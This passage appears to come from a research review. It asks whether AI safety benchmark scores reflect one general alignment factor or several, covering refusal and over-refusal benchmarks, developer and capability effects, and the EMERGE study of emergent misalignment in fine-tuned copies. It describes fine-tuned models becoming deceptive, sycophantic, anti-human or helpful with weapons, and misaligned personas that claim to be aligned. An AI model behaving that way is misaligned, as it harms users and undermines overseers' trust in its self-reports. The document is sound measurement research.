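Here θ is the language model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. Difficulty is the ability at which the probability of passing reaches 50%, and discrimination sets how steeply the probability rises around that point. If an item has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, a model with an ability of 0 passes it 12% of the time, and a model with an ability of 2 passes it 88% of the time. If the discrimination were 0.5, those figures would be 38% and 62%, and the item would separate the two models much less well. "Ability" is the traditional name for θ, but on a refusal benchmark it means a readiness to refuse.

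The researchers fitted this model to each benchmark separately, which gave every language model eight ability scores. They then ran a common factor analysis on the 134 language models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69%, but the CFI of 0.88 was still too low. Three factors explained 77% and reached a CFI of 0.97.

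The evidence against one factor is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. Parallel analysis kept three factors when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used common factors and two when they used principal components. RMSEA did not reach the usual standard for close fit with any number of factors. They also fitted models with one to four dimensions directly to the individual responses. A second dimension greatly improved predictions for language models held out of the fitting, a third helped less than half as much, and a fourth helped little. BIC, which penalises extra parameters, was best with two dimensions. They therefore treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion and use the third factor to describe some further structure.

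The three factors are called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness has three refusal benchmarks (HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB) at one end and OR-Bench-Hard at the other. TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer define truthfulness, while AdvBench and Health-ORSC define contextual harm. Refusal strictness correlates at 0.65 with contextual harm but at only 0.01 with truthfulness.

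### Whether refusal is one dimension

HarmBench, one of the benchmarks behind the refusal factor, may measure more than one thing. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) used data from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, to examine 81 models' responses to 398 HarmBench items. Half the items are direct harmful requests, a quarter embed one in a longer context, and a quarter ask for copyrighted text.

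The authors hid a fifth of the responses and compared how well different statistical models predicted them, measured by log-loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability assigned to what actually happened. The best one-dimensional model scored 0.322, and a model with three dimensions, one for each type of item, scored 0.258. This means the typical probability assigned to the correct outcome rose from 72% to 77%. The three-dimensional model did better in all five random splits of the data. A model with seven dimensions, based on subjects such as cybercrime and harassment, did about as well as the three-dimensional one, so the authors reject a single dimension but don't settle on how many there are.

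Copyright items account for most of the gain from separating direct and contextual requests. As Stewart and colleagues point out, whether a model reproduces protected text depends largely on what it memorised, which has little to do with recognising a dangerous request. When they removed the copyright items, the separation still improved predictions in every split, but log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278. This means the typical probability assigned to the observed outcome rose by about one percentage point. They say this supports some remaining structure but does not establish two distinct constructs. With all the items included, the direct and contextual dimensions correlated at 0.785.

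Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They tested 61 model configurations on harmful prompts in ten languages. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, so they inferred that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism. On another dataset the ratio was 3.31, just above their cutoff of 3, which they call borderline.

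An eigenvalue ratio is too lenient a test to establish a single factor. The invented data with separate hostility and unreliability factors had eigenvalues of 5.8 and 1.0, which would have passed easily. The 61 configurations also come from only 16 underlying models by five developers, and many differ only in sampling temperature.

The two refusal studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. In the HarmBench audit, refusals on different subjects, excluding copyright, mostly correlated between 0.65 and 0.85. How readily a model refuses requests on one dangerous subject is therefore a good predictor of how readily it refuses them on another. It is a weaker predictor of how the model handles disguised requests, and a much weaker one of how it handles requests involving copyright.

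### Why the answers differ

Petrova and Burden's rubric gives the highest score to the most appropriate and helpful response to each scenario, so a model that is good at working out what a situation calls for can score well on most of the 37 behaviours. Refusal benchmarks score only whether the model refuses. A model that refused every request would get full marks on HarmBench and none on OR-Bench-Hard, and scores on these two benchmarks have a strong negative correlation. The mean correlation across all eight benchmarks is only 0.10, but within a cluster of five harm benchmarks it is 0.57, close to Petrova and Burden's 0.54.

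The extra factors should not be attributed to over-refusal, because reversing the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard would flip the signs of its correlations without changing the number of factors. Over-refusal is one end of refusal strictness. Including it helps separate refusal strictness from contextual harm, because AdvBench and Health-ORSC do not share the trade-off with answering harmless requests.

The independence of truthfulness from refusal is harder to reconcile with a single factor, but "honesty" means different things in the two studies. In Petrova and Burden's scenarios, honesty mostly means not deceiving or flattering someone under pressure, and it loads 0.87 on their general factor. TruthfulQA scores depend partly on knowledge, and Petrova and Burden cite TruthfulQA as a safety benchmark that tracks capability. A model can know that a common belief is false and still lie about something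 else, so both results could be right.

Truthfulness and contextual harm also rest on only two benchmarks each. The single correlation within each pair (0.52 for truthfulness and 0.58 for contextual harm) cannot determine two loadings, so the estimates depend on weaker correlations with the other benchmarks. Two benchmarks can also appear to form a factor because of something else they share, and AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two scored by string matching. Do-Not-Answer grouped with TruthfulQA even though its designers built it to test refusal, which is another reason for caution. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their factor names summarise loadings and are not validated constructs.

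Petrova and Burden use 37 behaviours as indicators, which is plenty, but these cover some topics more than others. Eight concern manipulation and three concern robustness, so a factor specific to robustness would have little weight in the analysis even if it were real.

### Developer effort and general capability

Differences in developers' effort could by themselves produce a general factor among released models, as in the earlier example of careful and careless companies. So could differences in capability, if more capable models handle difficult conversations better. Petrova and Burden concede the first possibility, writing that their correlations could reflect "an artifact of developers applying similar training interventions across objectives".

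Their published scores give this reading some support. Differences between developers account for about 85% of the variance in the models' overall scores, compared with an average of about 35% if the 24 models were assigned to developers at random. All three Anthropic models are in the top four, and the three Mistral models are the bottom three. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, ranks seventh, well above most other open models. This suggests that the developer matters more than whether the weights are public.

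Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, found a similar pattern with a different method. He gave 18 models short passages with blanks to fill from a fixed set of options, then ranked five developers on each of 14 deficiencies, including several kinds of sycophancy, overconfidence and false balance. The rankings tended to agree, with a Kendall's W of 0.527 (0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement), equivalent to an average rank correlation of 0.49 between deficiencies. The rankings did not clearly agree on scales with no correct answer, such as attitudes to economic inequality.

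We would expect this contrast if developers differ in how hard they work on recognised faults. But it is weaker than it looks, because only three of the neutral scales had complete data, and with so few, even a W of 0.527 would not have been statistically significant. The 14 deficiencies also overlap, and one is a reversed version of another. A single small Llama model accounts for much of Meta's poor results, and Bosnjakovic reports that models from the same developer differ about as much as developers do.

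Capability is the other obvious candidate explanation for the general alignment factor. The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. Petrova and Burden had index values for 19 of their models, and these correlated at 0.72 with the factor, so the two share about 52% of their variance. With only 19 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9.

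Researchers also usually find a general factor when they analyse capability scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variance across ten benchmarks and 156 models. Epoch AI notes that capability correlates with training compute and release date, so correlations between benchmarks depend on the range of models compared. Petrova and Burden's sample runs from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, a range wide enough that general progress could raise many scores together.

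Capability probably does not explain the whole factor. If capability affects the 37 behaviours only through the general factor, and its correlation with that factor is 0.72, holding it constant would reduce the behaviours' mean correlation from 0.54 to about 0.36. The first component would still account for roughly 38% of the variance. Even if the true correlation between capability and the factor were 0.89, a mean correlation of about 0.2 would remain. Mistral Large 3 also scored below the much smaller Mistral Small 3.2, which would be unexpected if capability alone explained the factor.

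Safety scores also differ in whether they rise or fall with capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports that one version of BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated with capability at 0.77 and another at −0.37. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied models ranging from one billion to about a trillion parameters, but the scores did not reduce to a single factor. A wide range of capability is evidently not enough to produce a single factor when the tests reward conflicting behaviour.

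Differences between developers can also create additional factors. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a borderline second component of capability scores that favoured agentic tasks over vision and mathematics, a profile the author associated with Anthropic's Claude models. Petrova and Burden's averages show a similar difference in emphasis, as OpenAI's models led on robustness, where Anthropic's were weakest. In the HarmBench audit, 13 items separated OpenAI models from Anthropic models with the same overall refusal score. Only one did so after the researchers matched models separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests, although they warn that matching this finely can hide real differences between developers. The three-factor result therefore needs adjusting for developer as much as the one-factor result does.

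To make this adjustment, an analyst subtracts each developer's average from its models' scores on every behaviour, removes the variation that capability predicts, and factor-analyses the rest. Both steps are necessary because newer and larger models usually outscore older and smaller ones from the same developer. If the general factor remained, developer effort and capability could not fully explain it, and a shared disposition inside the models would become more plausible.

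If the factor disappeared after subtracting each developer's average, the result would be harder to interpret. A developer might improve all of its models' behaviour by instilling one general disposition, and the subtraction would remove that real common cause along with any correlation that arose because separate training programmes happened to coincide. Adjusting for capability raises a similar difficulty if understanding a situation is part of what makes a model behave well in it.

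Petrova and Burden's sample is too small for this analysis. Three of the nine developers contributed only one model each, and those models would drop out. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' collection of 192 models is much better suited, with 36 from Alibaba, 19 from Mistral, 17 from OpenAI and 16 from Google. However, it covers refusal and truthfulness rather than deception or manipulation under pressure.

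## Factor analyses that compare fine-tuned copies

Researchers who fine-tune the models themselves know what changed between one score and the next. They can give every copy the same training recipe, so developers' separate safety programmes can't make traits rise together during the experiment, although those programmes may still affect how easily fine-tuning changes each starting model. Domingues and colleagues built the EMERGE benchmark for this kind of comparison. They found that the changes in eight traits have an effective dimensionality of only 1.63, which suggests that the traits mostly move together. This seems to conflict with another of their results, that the misalignment rate most studies report leaves 40.5% of the variance in trait profiles unexplained.

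### How EMERGE scores a copy

The researchers took eight open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned a separate copy of each on each of thirteen datasets. They used one seed per combination, which gave 104 fine-tuned copies. One dataset contains insecure code. Others contain wrong answers in mathematics and science, misaligned political opinions, or bad advice on subjects such as medicine, law and car repair. Three are designed to train malice, hallucination or sycophancy directly.

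The test set has 3,202 prompts from established benchmarks, about 400 for each of eight traits: toxicity, anti-human sentiment, dangerous content, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. Each copy answers every prompt ten times, and a judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 on a rubric for the prompt's trait. A score below 30 counts as misaligned.

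Emergent misalignment means bad behaviour outside the training domain, so EMERGE removes prompts on any subject that the training data covered. A copy trained on insecure code, for example, gets no requests for malware. EMERGE also drops a trait score if the dataset trains that trait directly or if fewer than 100 prompts remain. This leaves 752 of the 832 possible trait scores.

EMERGE then expresses each change as a share of the room left to get worse:

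change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% scores 0.5 because it has made half of the possible increase, as has a model that goes from 80% to 90%. A score of 0 means no change, and a negative score means the percentage fell, which is an improvement.

The average change across all traits and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, which also lost some capability, to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, which hardly changed after training on any dataset. Control copies, nearly all trained on the same prompts with good answers, averaged −0.023, so the bad answers caused most of the damage, rather than fine-tuning itself. Deception changed most (0.429 on average) and CBRN least (0.042).

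Some traits are mixtures. The sycophancy score, for example, combines three sets of prompts. Copies became more willing to match a user's politics (0.248) and to accept a user's wrong answer (0.125), but no more willing to abandon a correct answer when the user asked if they were sure (0.005). A factor analysis that uses a single sycophancy score cannot detect this difference.

### What the figure of 1.63 contains

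The published variance shares are enough to reproduce the effective dimensionality, which is 1 divided by the sum of their squares. The first three components account for 77.5%, 9.8% and 4.1% of the variance, and their squares are 0.601, 0.010 and 0.002. The other five components share the remaining 8.6% and add at most 0.003. The total is about 0.614, which gives an effective dimensionality of 1.63. The first component alone would give 1.66, so the effective dimensionality adds little information beyond that component's 77.5% share.

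As with the invented sets earlier, either one factor or two could produce these numbers. If a single factor made every pair of traits correlate at 0.747, the effective dimensionality would be 1.63 and the first component would explain 78% of the variance. If there were two factors correlated at 0.78, with four traits each and trait correlations of 0.85 within groups and 0.66 between them, the values would be 1.63 and 77%.

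Domingues and colleagues compared their result with a baseline made by shuffling the trait labels, which had an effective dimensionality of 7.38. Shuffling breaks every correlation between traits, so the comparison rules out eight independent traits, which few people would have proposed. It doesn't show whether there is one factor or two.

The smaller components are more informative. The second consists mostly of deception (weight 0.86) and the third mostly of CBRN (weight 0.83). The share of a trait's variance that a component accounts for is the trait's squared weight times the component's eigenvalue. The second component's eigenvalue is 0.098 × 8 = 0.78, so it accounts for 0.86² × 0.78, or 58%, of the variance in deception. The first component therefore accounts for at most 42% of that variance. It accounts for at least 36%, because its eigenvalue is 6.2 and no trait has a weight below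 0.24 on it. For the trait with the highest weight on the first component, 0.39, the share is 94%.

By these figures, deception is not a facet of the general factor, because that factor accounts for less than half of the variation in deception scores. This conclusion is tentative, because if noise made up more than about a fifth of the variation, the general factor could still account for most of the rest. Resampling the prompts barely changes the scores, but each combination was trained only once, so it is unknown how much they would change with a different seed.

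A component that consists mostly of one trait is also poor evidence for a second factor, because a factor that affects only one score can't be distinguished from variance specific to that score. A researcher would need several separate measures of deception to tell the two apart.

### What centring removes

Before computing the correlations, Domingues and colleagues centred the scores by dataset. They averaged the profiles of the eight copies trained on each dataset and subtracted that average from each copy's profile. An invented example with two datasets and two starting models shows how much this step matters. Dataset A mainly teaches deception, dataset B mainly teaches toxicity, and one starting model is more susceptible than the other. Each cell gives the deception score first and the toxicity score second.

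| Copy | Change in score | After centring by dataset | After centring by starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible model, dataset A | 70, 30 | +10, +10 | +20, −20 |
| Susceptible model, dataset B | 30, 70 | +10, +10 | −20, +20 |
| Resistant model, dataset A | 50, 10 | −10, −10 | +20, −20 |
| Resistant model, dataset B | 10, 50 | −10, −10 | −20, +20 |
| Correlation | −0.6 | 1 | −1 |

After centring by dataset, the two traits look like one factor because the remaining differences are in how susceptible the starting models are, and a more susceptible model gets worse on both traits. Centring by starting model instead leaves the differences between datasets, which make the traits look like opposites.

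EMERGE's figure of 1.63 comes from scores centred by dataset, so it mostly describes how susceptible the eight starting models are. The models rank similarly across datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.80, so little else is left in the centred scores. A model susceptible to one trait is usually susceptible to the others. But testing whether the traits can vary separately requires checking whether some training data raises deception more than toxicity while other data does the reverse, and centring by dataset removes those differences.

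Domingues and colleagues deleted the differences in which traits each dataset affects because they wanted the correlations between traits within a fine-tuning run. Keeping those differences can also mislead. If one dataset happens to contain both lies and insults and another contains neither, deception and toxicity will rise together across datasets even if they have nothing in common inside the model.

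An analyst can also centre by both, subtracting each dataset's average and each starting model's average and then adding back the overall average. In the invented example nothing is left, because susceptibility and dataset explain every score. In real data, the remainder is the difference between each score and what the two averages predict. For example, a copy of Llama might react more to bad legal advice than Llama's average and the dataset's average would predict. If copies that are more deceptive than predicted also tend to be more toxic than predicted, general susceptibility and the dataset's average content can't explain it, and a shared mechanism becomes more plausible. The remainder also contains all the random variation between training runs, so this analysis needs several seeds.

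Domingues and colleagues report only the version centred by dataset. The average profiles they publish for each starting model show that its results may depend heavily on two extreme models. Across all eight averages, deception and anti-human sentiment correlate at 0.75. Without Ministral-3-14B, which got much worse on nearly everything, and Qwen3.8-27B, which did not change, the correlation falls to 0.13 (or 0.45 if the changes are left in percentage points). The correlation between hallucination and toxicity falls only from 0.97 to 0.93. Six models are too few for a firm estimate, but the contrast fits the earlier sign that deception is distinct from the other traits.

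### What a single rate leaves out

Domingues and colleagues also asked their 104 copies the eight open-ended questions usually used to calculate a misalignment rate. That rate has a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average change in the eight traits, but it leaves 40.5% of the variance in the profiles unexplained. It explains 79% of the variance in anti-human sentiment, 43% in sycophancy and only 28% in deception.

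This is consistent with the 77.5% because the first component is the best possible single summary of the centred scores, whereas the eight-question rate is a separate measure, applied to profiles that still include the differences between datasets. Even if there were only one factor, a poor measure of it would leave variance unexplained. However, an extended set of 56 questions still left 35.8% unexplained, so the small number of questions accounts for only a small part of the unexplained variance.

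The researchers also compared pairs of copies with identical rates. In 68% of these 1,317 pairs, at least one trait differed by more than 0.20. The largest difference in each pair had a median of 0.28, four times what they found when they scored one copy on different samples of prompts.

Most of the 1,317 tied pairs are probably tied at zero. If 51 copies had scored zero, they would form 51 × 50 / 2 = 1,275 tied pairs, while 52 would form 1,326, so at most 51 copies can have scored zero. Domingues and colleagues do not report the actual number, but it is probably close to 51. If only 40 copies had scored zero, they would form 780 tied pairs, and the other 64 copies would have to produce 537 exact ties at higher rates. The sixteen copies trained on insecure code and on wrong mathematics had an average rate of 0.00.

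A tie at zero means that neither copy gave a misaligned answer to the eight questions, which is weaker evidence than two copies that are equally and visibly misaligned in different ways. The mathematics copies became noticeably more deceptive (0.31) without giving a misaligned answer to the usual questions. Deception may be a separate trait, or there may be one factor, a small amount of which is enough to make a model lie but not to make it express contempt for humanity. The second explanation also fits the finding that deception was the trait that differed most in 63% of the pairs with a gap above 0.20. At higher rates the profiles look more alike, and the five copies with rates between 0.45 and 0.48 overlap substantially, but this may only be because badly misaligned models have less room to differ.

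### The order-reversal test

Correlations measure how close the relation between two traits is to a straight line, so they cannot separate these two explanations well. State-trace analysis, a test from psychology, allows for curves. It assumes only that each trait score never falls as the factor rises. If one factor drives both deception and anti-human sentiment, a copy with more of the factor must score at least as high on both, so copy A cannot be more deceptive than copy B but less anti-human. Plotted against each other, the two scores must fall on a single rising curve, which can have any shape.

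Under this test, a rise in mostly one trait is not enough to show that the trait is a separate factor. Gemma-4-31B's deception score rose by 0.425 while none of its other traits rose by more than 0.066, but a single factor would produce the same pattern if deception responded to it first. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* makes the general point about human studies: a treatment that affects one task but not another is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that there are several dimensions. Many such findings depend on assuming that scores rise linearly with the underlying variable.

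EMERGE contains some reversals, which are harder to explain away. The table gives average changes over the thirteen datasets, first in percentage points and then as a share of the maximum possible worsening.

| Starting model | Deception rate before | Change in deception | Change in anti-human sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 35 points (0.587) | 24 points (0.241) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46% | 24 points (0.446) | 35 points (0.354) |
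| Gemma-4-31B | 70% | 12 points (0.425) | 7 points (0.066) |
| Qwen3-32B | 57% | 14 points (0.334) | 24 points (0.244) |

Gemma-3-12B became more deceptive than Llama-3.3-70B but less anti-human. This holds on both scales, and the two models' 95% intervals, which account for the choice of prompts, are far apart on both traits.

Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-32B also reverse on EMERGE's adjusted scale, but not in percentage points, where Qwen3-32B changed more on both traits. Gemma-4-31B already gave deceptive answers 70% of the time, so EMERGE divides its 12-point rise by the 30 points that remained. This adjustment can create a reversal because it stretches the scale by a different amount for each model. A reversal that depends on the choice of scale should not count as evidence for a second factor.

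Only two of the 28 pairs of starting models show a reversal between deception and anti-human sentiment that appears on both scales and is clearly larger than the uncertainty from the prompts. Both pairs include Llama-3.3-70B, once with Gemma-3-12B and once with Gemma-3-4B. The two Gemma models are closely related, so these pairs are more like one observation than two.

A single factor could produce even a clear reversal between starting models if it affects some models more than others, and the test assumes that it doesn't. For example, Google may have trained its Gemma 3 models more thoroughly than Meta trained Llama to never disparage humans. The same amount of general misalignment would then produce fewer anti-human statements in Gemma than in Llama, which could cause the reversal.

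Averaging over datasets can also reverse the order of two starting models from one trait to another, even when a single factor determines both traits. Suppose deception scores are 0, 50 and 60 at low, medium and high levels of the factor, and anti-human scores are 0, 10 and 50. One starting model reaches the medium level on both of two datasets, so it averages 50 for deception and 10 for anti-human sentiment. Another reaches the high level on one dataset and stays low on the other, so it averages 30 and 25. The first model therefore averages higher on deception but lower on anti-human sentiment, although no individual copy scores higher than another on one trait and lower on the other.

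Results for single datasets partly address this problem. After training on insecure code, the eight starting models rank in the same order on hallucination and discrimination, as one factor would predict. Their order on deception has a rank correlation of −0.19 with that order, so reversals must be common even between individual copies. After training on wrong science answers, however, the order on deception has a rank correlation of 0.90 with the order of the models' overall changes. Some of the insecure-code reversals may be noise, since several models hardly changed. The published rankings also use the adjusted scale.

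The cleanest version of the test would compare copies of one starting model trained on different datasets. Each model in EMERGE has thirteen copies, which form 78 pairs. A factor should have much the same effect on all copies of one model. If bad medical advice made Llama more deceptive but less toxic than bad financial advice did, a difference between Llama and Gemma could not explain it, and averaging would not matter either. Domingues and colleagues have the scores for this test but did not run it.

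A reversal could still mean that the test's assumption has failed. *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* notes that a relation that rises and then falls implies either at least two underlying variables or a score that does not rise steadily with a single variable. Deception scores might behave in this second way. A mildly misaligned model may lie to seem harmless, while an openly hostile model has no reason to hide anything, so deception scores could fall as misalignment grows.

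Passing the test is weaker evidence for one factor than failing it is for several. *Multiple latent variables but functionally dependent output mappings*, a study of face recognition, describes how several underlying variables can still produce one rising curve, for example if every condition in the experiment changes them in step. Thirteen datasets that all contain bad advice might change two factors of misalignment in step. *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* shows, in simulations of sentence ratings, that two highly correlated properties also produce a thin line that looks one-dimensional.

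According to *On the dimensional indeterminacy of one-wave factor analysis under causal effects* (2020), if two factors influence each other over time and settle into equilibrium, a single round of measurement will show only one factor. Finding more than one factor in a single round is evidence against a single cause, but finding one factor is consistent with one cause or several. It is unclear how far this applies to EMERGE, because traits may not reach equilibrium in one pass through a training dataset.

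### Two kinds of misaligned persona

In a smaller study, *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) made the comparison that EMERGE's centring removed. They trained copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on six datasets and tested whether each copy's description of itself matched its behaviour. To measure behaviour, they asked 350 questions about stereotypes, dangerous advice and sensitive social topics, and counted how many drew at least one harmful answer in ten attempts. They also gave each copy descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled more.

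Copies trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports advice and bad medical advice gave harmful answers to 87–93% of the questions and chose the misaligned description 96–100% of the time. Copies trained on bad legal and security advice were about as harmful, at 92% and 97%, and the insecure-code copy reached 65%, but these three chose the aligned description every time. They did shift partially on a separate self-assessment, scored from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), where they scored 0.28–0.41, against 0.04 for the original model. Weckauff and colleagues call the financial, sports and medical copies "coherent" personas and the other three "inverted".

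A second task gave similar results. The researchers showed each copy one of its own answers next to an invented alternative and asked which it would be more likely to write. When its own answer was harmful, the financial copy chose it 99% of the time and the insecure-code copy chose it 14% of the time. The insecure-code copy chose its own harmless answers 97% of the time.

The security copy gave harmful answers to more questions than any of the coherent copies did, but it never chose the misaligned description. A single factor that makes both behaviors more likely could not produce this order reversal among copies of one starting model. The split also appeared, though less sharply, in a partial replication with Llama 3.1 70B, where the coherent copies chose the misaligned description 76–95% of the time and the inverted copies chose it 1–14% of the time.

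The reversal separates what a model does from the description it chooses for itself. It does not show that harmful behaviour consists of several traits, because the study gave each answer a single harmfulness score. The copies' activations suggest that harmful behaviour has something in common across the two groups. Weckauff and colleagues found the direction in each copy's activations that distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones. The medical copy's direction was similar to those of the legal and security copies, with cosine similarities of 0.70–0.72, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Within each copy, the direction for harmful behaviour was nearly unrelated to the direction for self-description. Weckauff and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, and the two directions come from different kinds of prompts, which might be enough to make them look unrelated.

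It is also unclear whether the subject of the training data causes the split. All three datasets behind the coherent personas come from one earlier paper, and none of the datasets behind the inverted personas do. The three may share a writing style, or be similarly blatant, in a way that leads a model to identify itself as a villain whatever the subject. Weckauff and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which property of the data matters. Researchers could test this by writing financial, medical, legal and security advice in the same style, training several copies of a model on each, and checking whether the two personas still divide by subject.

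## Incoherence and lost capability as a false common factor

The trait scores of fine-tuned copies could rise together because fine-tuning damages some copies more than others. A damaged copy may ramble, reply to a personal question with computer code, or forget facts it used to know. If a judge marks such answers as misaligned on every trait, all of that copy's scores go up. A factor analysis will then produce a general factor that reflects the damage rather than hostility or dishonesty.

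### How damage produces a factor

Suppose that a share c of a copy's responses is incoherent, and that a judge marks a fraction q of these as misaligned on every trait. Among the copy's coherent responses, the misalignment rate is a for one trait and b for another. The measured scores are then

score A = (1 − c)a + cq

score B = (1 − c)b + cq

If a, b and c vary independently across copies, the two traits have nothing to do with each other. Their scores still have a covariance (the quantity that becomes a correlation when divided by both standard deviations) of

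Var(c)(q − μa)(q − μb)

where μa and μb are the averages of a and b across copies.

Suppose the share of incoherent responses is spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, which gives it a variance of 0.0133. The judge marks half of the incoherent responses as misaligned, and the average rate among coherent responses is 0.1 for both traits. The covariance between the two trait scores is then 0.0133 × (0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.00213. If the rates among coherent responses have a standard deviation of 0.05, each score has a variance of 0.00377, so the scores correlate at 0.57 even though the traits are unrelated.

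With eight such traits, the first component would explain 62% of the variance. A one-factor model would fit perfectly, every tetrad difference would be zero, and every trait would load 0.75 on the factor. None of the tests described so far could show that the factor is incoherence, because incoherence is a common cause of the scores.

Incoherence can also create the appearance of several factors, because q can differ between traits. A garbled reply to a request for bomb-making instructions contains nothing usable, so a judge may rate it harmless, but a garbled reply to a factual question is probably wrong. If q is 0 for the first trait and 0.5 for the second, and both averages are 0.1, the covariance is negative and the traits appear to be opposed.

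Incoherence hardly affects a trait whose average rate is close to q. The starting models in EMERGE gave deceptive answers 40–70% of the time but rarely gave toxic or anti-human ones. If a judge marked half of all incoherent responses as misaligned, incoherence would raise the rates of most other traits together and leave deception nearly unchanged. Deception would then look like a separate trait only because of its high starting rate. EMERGE filters out incoherent responses, so this can't directly explain its results, but it could easily happen in a study without a filter.

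### What the coherence filter changes

The usual filter comes from Betley and colleagues. A judge rates each response from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, and a response counts as misaligned only if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. In EMERGE's rubric, a coherence score of 50 means the response is partly meaningful but confused or rambling. If a researcher also removes the incoherent responses from the total, the misalignment score becomes the rate among coherent responses, and the false correlation of 0.57 disappears.

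Filtering out incoherent responses works only if misaligned and harmless answers are equally likely to be incoherent. Suppose a copy attempts a misaligned answer to 30% of prompts and garbles half of those answers, but none of its harmless ones. Its filtered rate is 15/85, or 18%. A copy with the same tendencies that garbles nothing scores 30%. If copies differ in how often they garble harmful answers, their filtered scores on all traits will shift together, and the filter will reintroduce a common factor. The filter also leaves damaged copies with fewer responses, which makes their scores noisier.

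The selection problem arises in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025). Cundy trained copies of a Qwen coding model on insecure code with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and varied the size of that set (its rank) from 2 to 512, with three seeds at each of 18 ranks. Misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50, though it was only around 2% overall and came mostly from two questions. Copies with higher ranks learned the coding task better, but copies that learned it better also replied to ordinary questions with code snippets more often, and the judge generally rated these replies as less coherent. The filter therefore discarded more answers from the copies that had learned most, which may explain some of the fall in misalignment at high ranks. Cundy calls this a confounding factor "that's hard to remove".

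Domingues and colleagues cite Dickson's *The Devil in the Details* (2025) as showing that measured rates of emergent misalignment are highly sensitive to response format. If some copies answer in code or another format more often than others, format alone could raise or lower several of their trait scores together, even when every answer is readable.

In one case, the treatment of incoherent responses changed the shape of a trend. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, identified a small set of directions in a Qwen model's activations that separates reckless speakers from cautious ones, then added these directions to the original model in increasing doses. The misalignment rate rose from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, with at least 98% of responses still coherent. The measured rate fell at higher doses, even though 87% of the coherent responses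 at the first of those doses were misaligned. Both results can hold only if incoherent responses stayed in the total and counted as not misaligned.

A fall of this kind would violate the main assumption of the order-reversal test. If a strong dose garbles more answers about one trait than about another, a copy with more of the factor can score lower on the first trait and higher on the second, which would make a single factor look like two.

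### Lost capability in coherent answers

A damaged model can also give clear, confident answers that are wrong, which no coherence filter will catch. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that studies of emergent misalignment seldom rule out simpler explanations like this kind of damage. Fine-tuning can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. The model may lose some of its reasoning ability or original safety training without acquiring anything like a malicious persona. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that some studies, including Betley and colleagues', found little loss on standard capability benchmarks. They want researchers to test a wider range of abilities and report coherence as well.

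Gupta and colleagues also tested whether strange but harmless data has a similar effect. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences and, separately, on scatological themes. Among responses that passed the coherence filter, 5.88% were misaligned after training on the first dataset and 4.52% after the second. These rates are small, but similar to some that researchers report for harmful data.

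Safety training restrains many kinds of bad behaviour, so its erosion would be a real common cause of several traits, but lost knowledge should mostly raise the scores that depend on correct answers. EMERGE judges four traits (hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination) against a reference answer, and the other four by whether the response avoids harmful content. A copy that has lost knowledge of history will hallucinate more, but losing knowledge of chemistry may make its help with weapons less useful. Lost knowledge is therefore more likely to produce a false factor for the first four traits than a false general factor. Among released models, capability differences can affect a much wider range of scores.

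### What EMERGE's checks rule out

The control copies in EMERGE provide good evidence that lost capability is not the main explanation. Their average change was −0.023, compared with 0.233 for the copies trained on bad answers. On benchmarks of science knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following, the controls gained 0.14 percentage points on average and the other copies lost only 1.36. The exception among the controls was Ministral-3-14B, which reached 0.275 after training on secure code, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Domingues and colleagues accept that for this model, part of the change after training on insecure code may come from training on code in general.

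The controls are less informative about incoherence. Training on bad answers may make a copy both less coherent and more misaligned than training on good answers does. The comparison would rule out incoherence as an explanation only if both sets of copies had lost about the same amount of coherence.

Domingues and colleagues also correlated changes in capability with changes in the four traits they score against a reference answer. The correlations were −0.27 for hallucination, −0.16 for deception, −0.07 for sycophancy and −0.04 for discrimination. If capability loss were the only link between two traits, the correlation between them would be the product of their correlations with capability, which is at most 0.27 × 0.16 ≈ 0.04. The typical correlation between traits in EMERGE is about 0.75. Noise in the capability scores makes 0.04 an underestimate, but only extreme noise could account for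 so large a difference. The three capability benchmarks could still miss an ability whose loss links the traits.

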